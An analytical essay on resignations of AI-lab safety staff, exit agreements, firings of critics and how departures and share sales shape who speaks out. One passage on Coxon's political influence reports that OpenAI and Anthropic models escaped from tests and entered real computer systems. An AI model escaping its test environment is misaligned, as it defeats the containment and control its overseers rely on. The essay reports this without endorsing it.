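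Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The day after the resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

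A few weeks later, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI rushes from launch to launch and that AI companies need the rigour of nuclear power plants, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI's method of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable, in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

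Losing a job has become a more visible risk for OpenAI's critics than losing vested shares. Shortly before Robinson's essay, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Checking this would require knowing how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff who had not criticised it.

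*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) takes the dismissals as a sign that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. SB 53 changes this only slightly, because the state does not have to publish the individual incident reports it receives.

### Whether to leave or stay

Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning, endorsed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, and on 8 October 2026 he asked staff who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, argues that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of getting the next model ready to release. He admits there are good reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders.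 He has an interest in the outcome because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit safety-focused staff.

Many safety researchers who stay at AI companies believe that someone less careful would replace them, a view Joe Benton often heard while working on Anthropic's safety team. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton explains leaving by arguing that politicians will not restrain AI companies while nobody outside can see what they are building. Benton therefore chose METR, which assesses those companies, and so could leave without giving up all access to them.

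Staff can also change a company's behaviour from inside. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes stricter AI regulation. By the end of September 2026 he was withdrawing his support after a backlash, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe the staff's role. The couple had already given half of the money and the election was five weeks away, so the staff won less than the headline suggests. Still, few, if any, former employees seem to have had as direct an effect on an OpenAI executive's political spending.

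Executives listen to unhappy staff partly because those staff might leave, and the threat is more believable if some of their colleagues have already gone. But the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, though they would have been its most effective critics if they had stayed.

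Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees think it is moving too fast. Eighty of them resign, and the company hires 80 replacements, eight of whom share the concern. That leaves 128 concerned employees, or about 13% of staff, although nobody has changed their mind. If the resignations also persuade 20 of the remaining staff, the proportion is still only about 15%. A staff survey would show less concern than before, even though the departures had made some people more concerned.

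OpenAI may have gone through something like this. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that the number of its staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Coxon told Time, in a passage Bengio quotes, that those who stay have an attitude of "almost resignation" about the race and try only to make their own work as safe as they can. They may have become fatalistic after watching others leave, or the people who could not accept the race may already have left.

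Coxon's departure prompted two current Anthropic employees to agree with him publicly. It also led Benton, who had left about ten days earlier, to write an explanation sooner than planned. Benton points out that Hubinger has worked on these risks for almost a decade. Coxon therefore influenced when Hubinger and Benton spoke, but probably did not change their views.

### Departures, press reports and legal risk

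OpenAI kept its exit terms for about five years while staff came and went, then abandoned them within five days of Piper's first report. The reports depended on former employees who kept the documents and risked their shares to disclose them, so the press and the former employees probably needed each other to get the terms dropped.

According to Kwon, his team noticed the provision at about the time Kokotajlo was leaving, which would mean that people who refused to sign deserve more of the credit. But OpenAI's representatives were still pressing people to sign that spring, and the company released nobody until after the press reports.

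Current staff probably mattered too, because OpenAI needed them far more than it needed former staff to stay silent. Current employees owned shares under the same terms, and Vox's sources described an uproar inside the company.

Fear of the SEC is a weaker explanation. The whistleblowers' complaint became public two months after OpenAI changed its terms. OpenAI's lawyers might have expected one, but in 2023 the SEC had fined another private company, Monolith Resources, only $225,000 for making departing employees waive their right to whistleblower rewards. A fine that size would hardly worry a company worth $80 billion. The lawyers may have been more concerned that a court would refuse to enforce the agreements.

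Coxon's influence on politics is harder to isolate. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said the next day that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. But Sanders had already called for AI regulation, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer that their models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems. Those incidents contributed to Coxon's resignation and also alarmed politicians, so Sanders might have planned the bill without Coxon's posts.

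Daily data could show part of his effect. If news coverage and searches about AI risk jumped on 9 September and no other major AI story broke that day, his posts would be the likely cause. A jump in attention would still be weak evidence that he influenced how any member of Congress later voted.

### Comparing criticism with share sales

If unsold shares keep people quiet, former staff should criticise a company more often after they have had a chance to sell. In a hypothetical case, 2% of OpenAI's former staff criticise it in the six months before a tender offer and 5% do so in the six months after. Over the same period, criticism by former Google DeepMind staff of their old employer rises from 2% to 4%, although they could sell their Alphabet shares all along. General alarm about AI then probably explains two of the three extra points:

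(5 − 2) − (4 − 2) = 1 percentage point

Even that might not be an effect of the sale, because someone who already plans to criticise the company has good reason to sell first. OpenAI's October 2025 sale allows a better comparison, because it was open only to people who had worked there for at least two years. People who left after 23 months probably resemble those who left after 25, but only the second group could sell.

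Researchers could also compare two groups of former OpenAI staff. In May 2024, the company freed those who had signed its exit agreement to speak, while people who left before 2019 had never faced the threat to their shares. If criticism then rose more among the signers, the agreement had probably been keeping them quiet. But the people who left earlier would also have had less recent information to reveal, so a researcher would need to count only criticism of things that both groups had seen.

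Another test will come in May 2027, when Anthropic's restrictions on selling staff shares end. If some former employees are waiting to sell before they criticise the company, more of them should speak out after that. Those who still own shares will have no reason to fear that Anthropic will block a sale, but they may stay silent to protect the price.

### Who speaks out

Public critics are a poor guide to what the typical departing employee thinks, because contented people rarely announce why they changed jobs. Suppose 100 people leave a company and 20 of them consider it reckless. If 10 of those 20 say so publicly and only two of the other 80 publicly defend the company, then 10 of the 12 people who speak publicly, or 83%, call it reckless, although only 20% of those who left think so.

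Exit agreements bias public testimony in the opposite direction by suppressing criticism. If the company's agreement had silenced nine of the ten critics, the public would have heard one critic and two defenders. Before May 2024, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether a former employee who said nothing was satisfied or had signed an exit agreement.

Money also affects who speaks out. Kokotajlo was willing to lose most of his family's wealth, and few people would do the same. Coxon had no Anthropic shares to protect. Robinson had been at OpenAI long enough for most of a typical four-year grant to vest. Someone with children, a large mortgage and three years of unsold shares might agree with all of them but keep quiet.

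Giving up money is good evidence that a critic is sincere, but not that the critic is right or that many colleagues agree. An anonymous survey of everyone who left a company in a given year, including those who joined its rivals, would give a much better idea of how common such views are.
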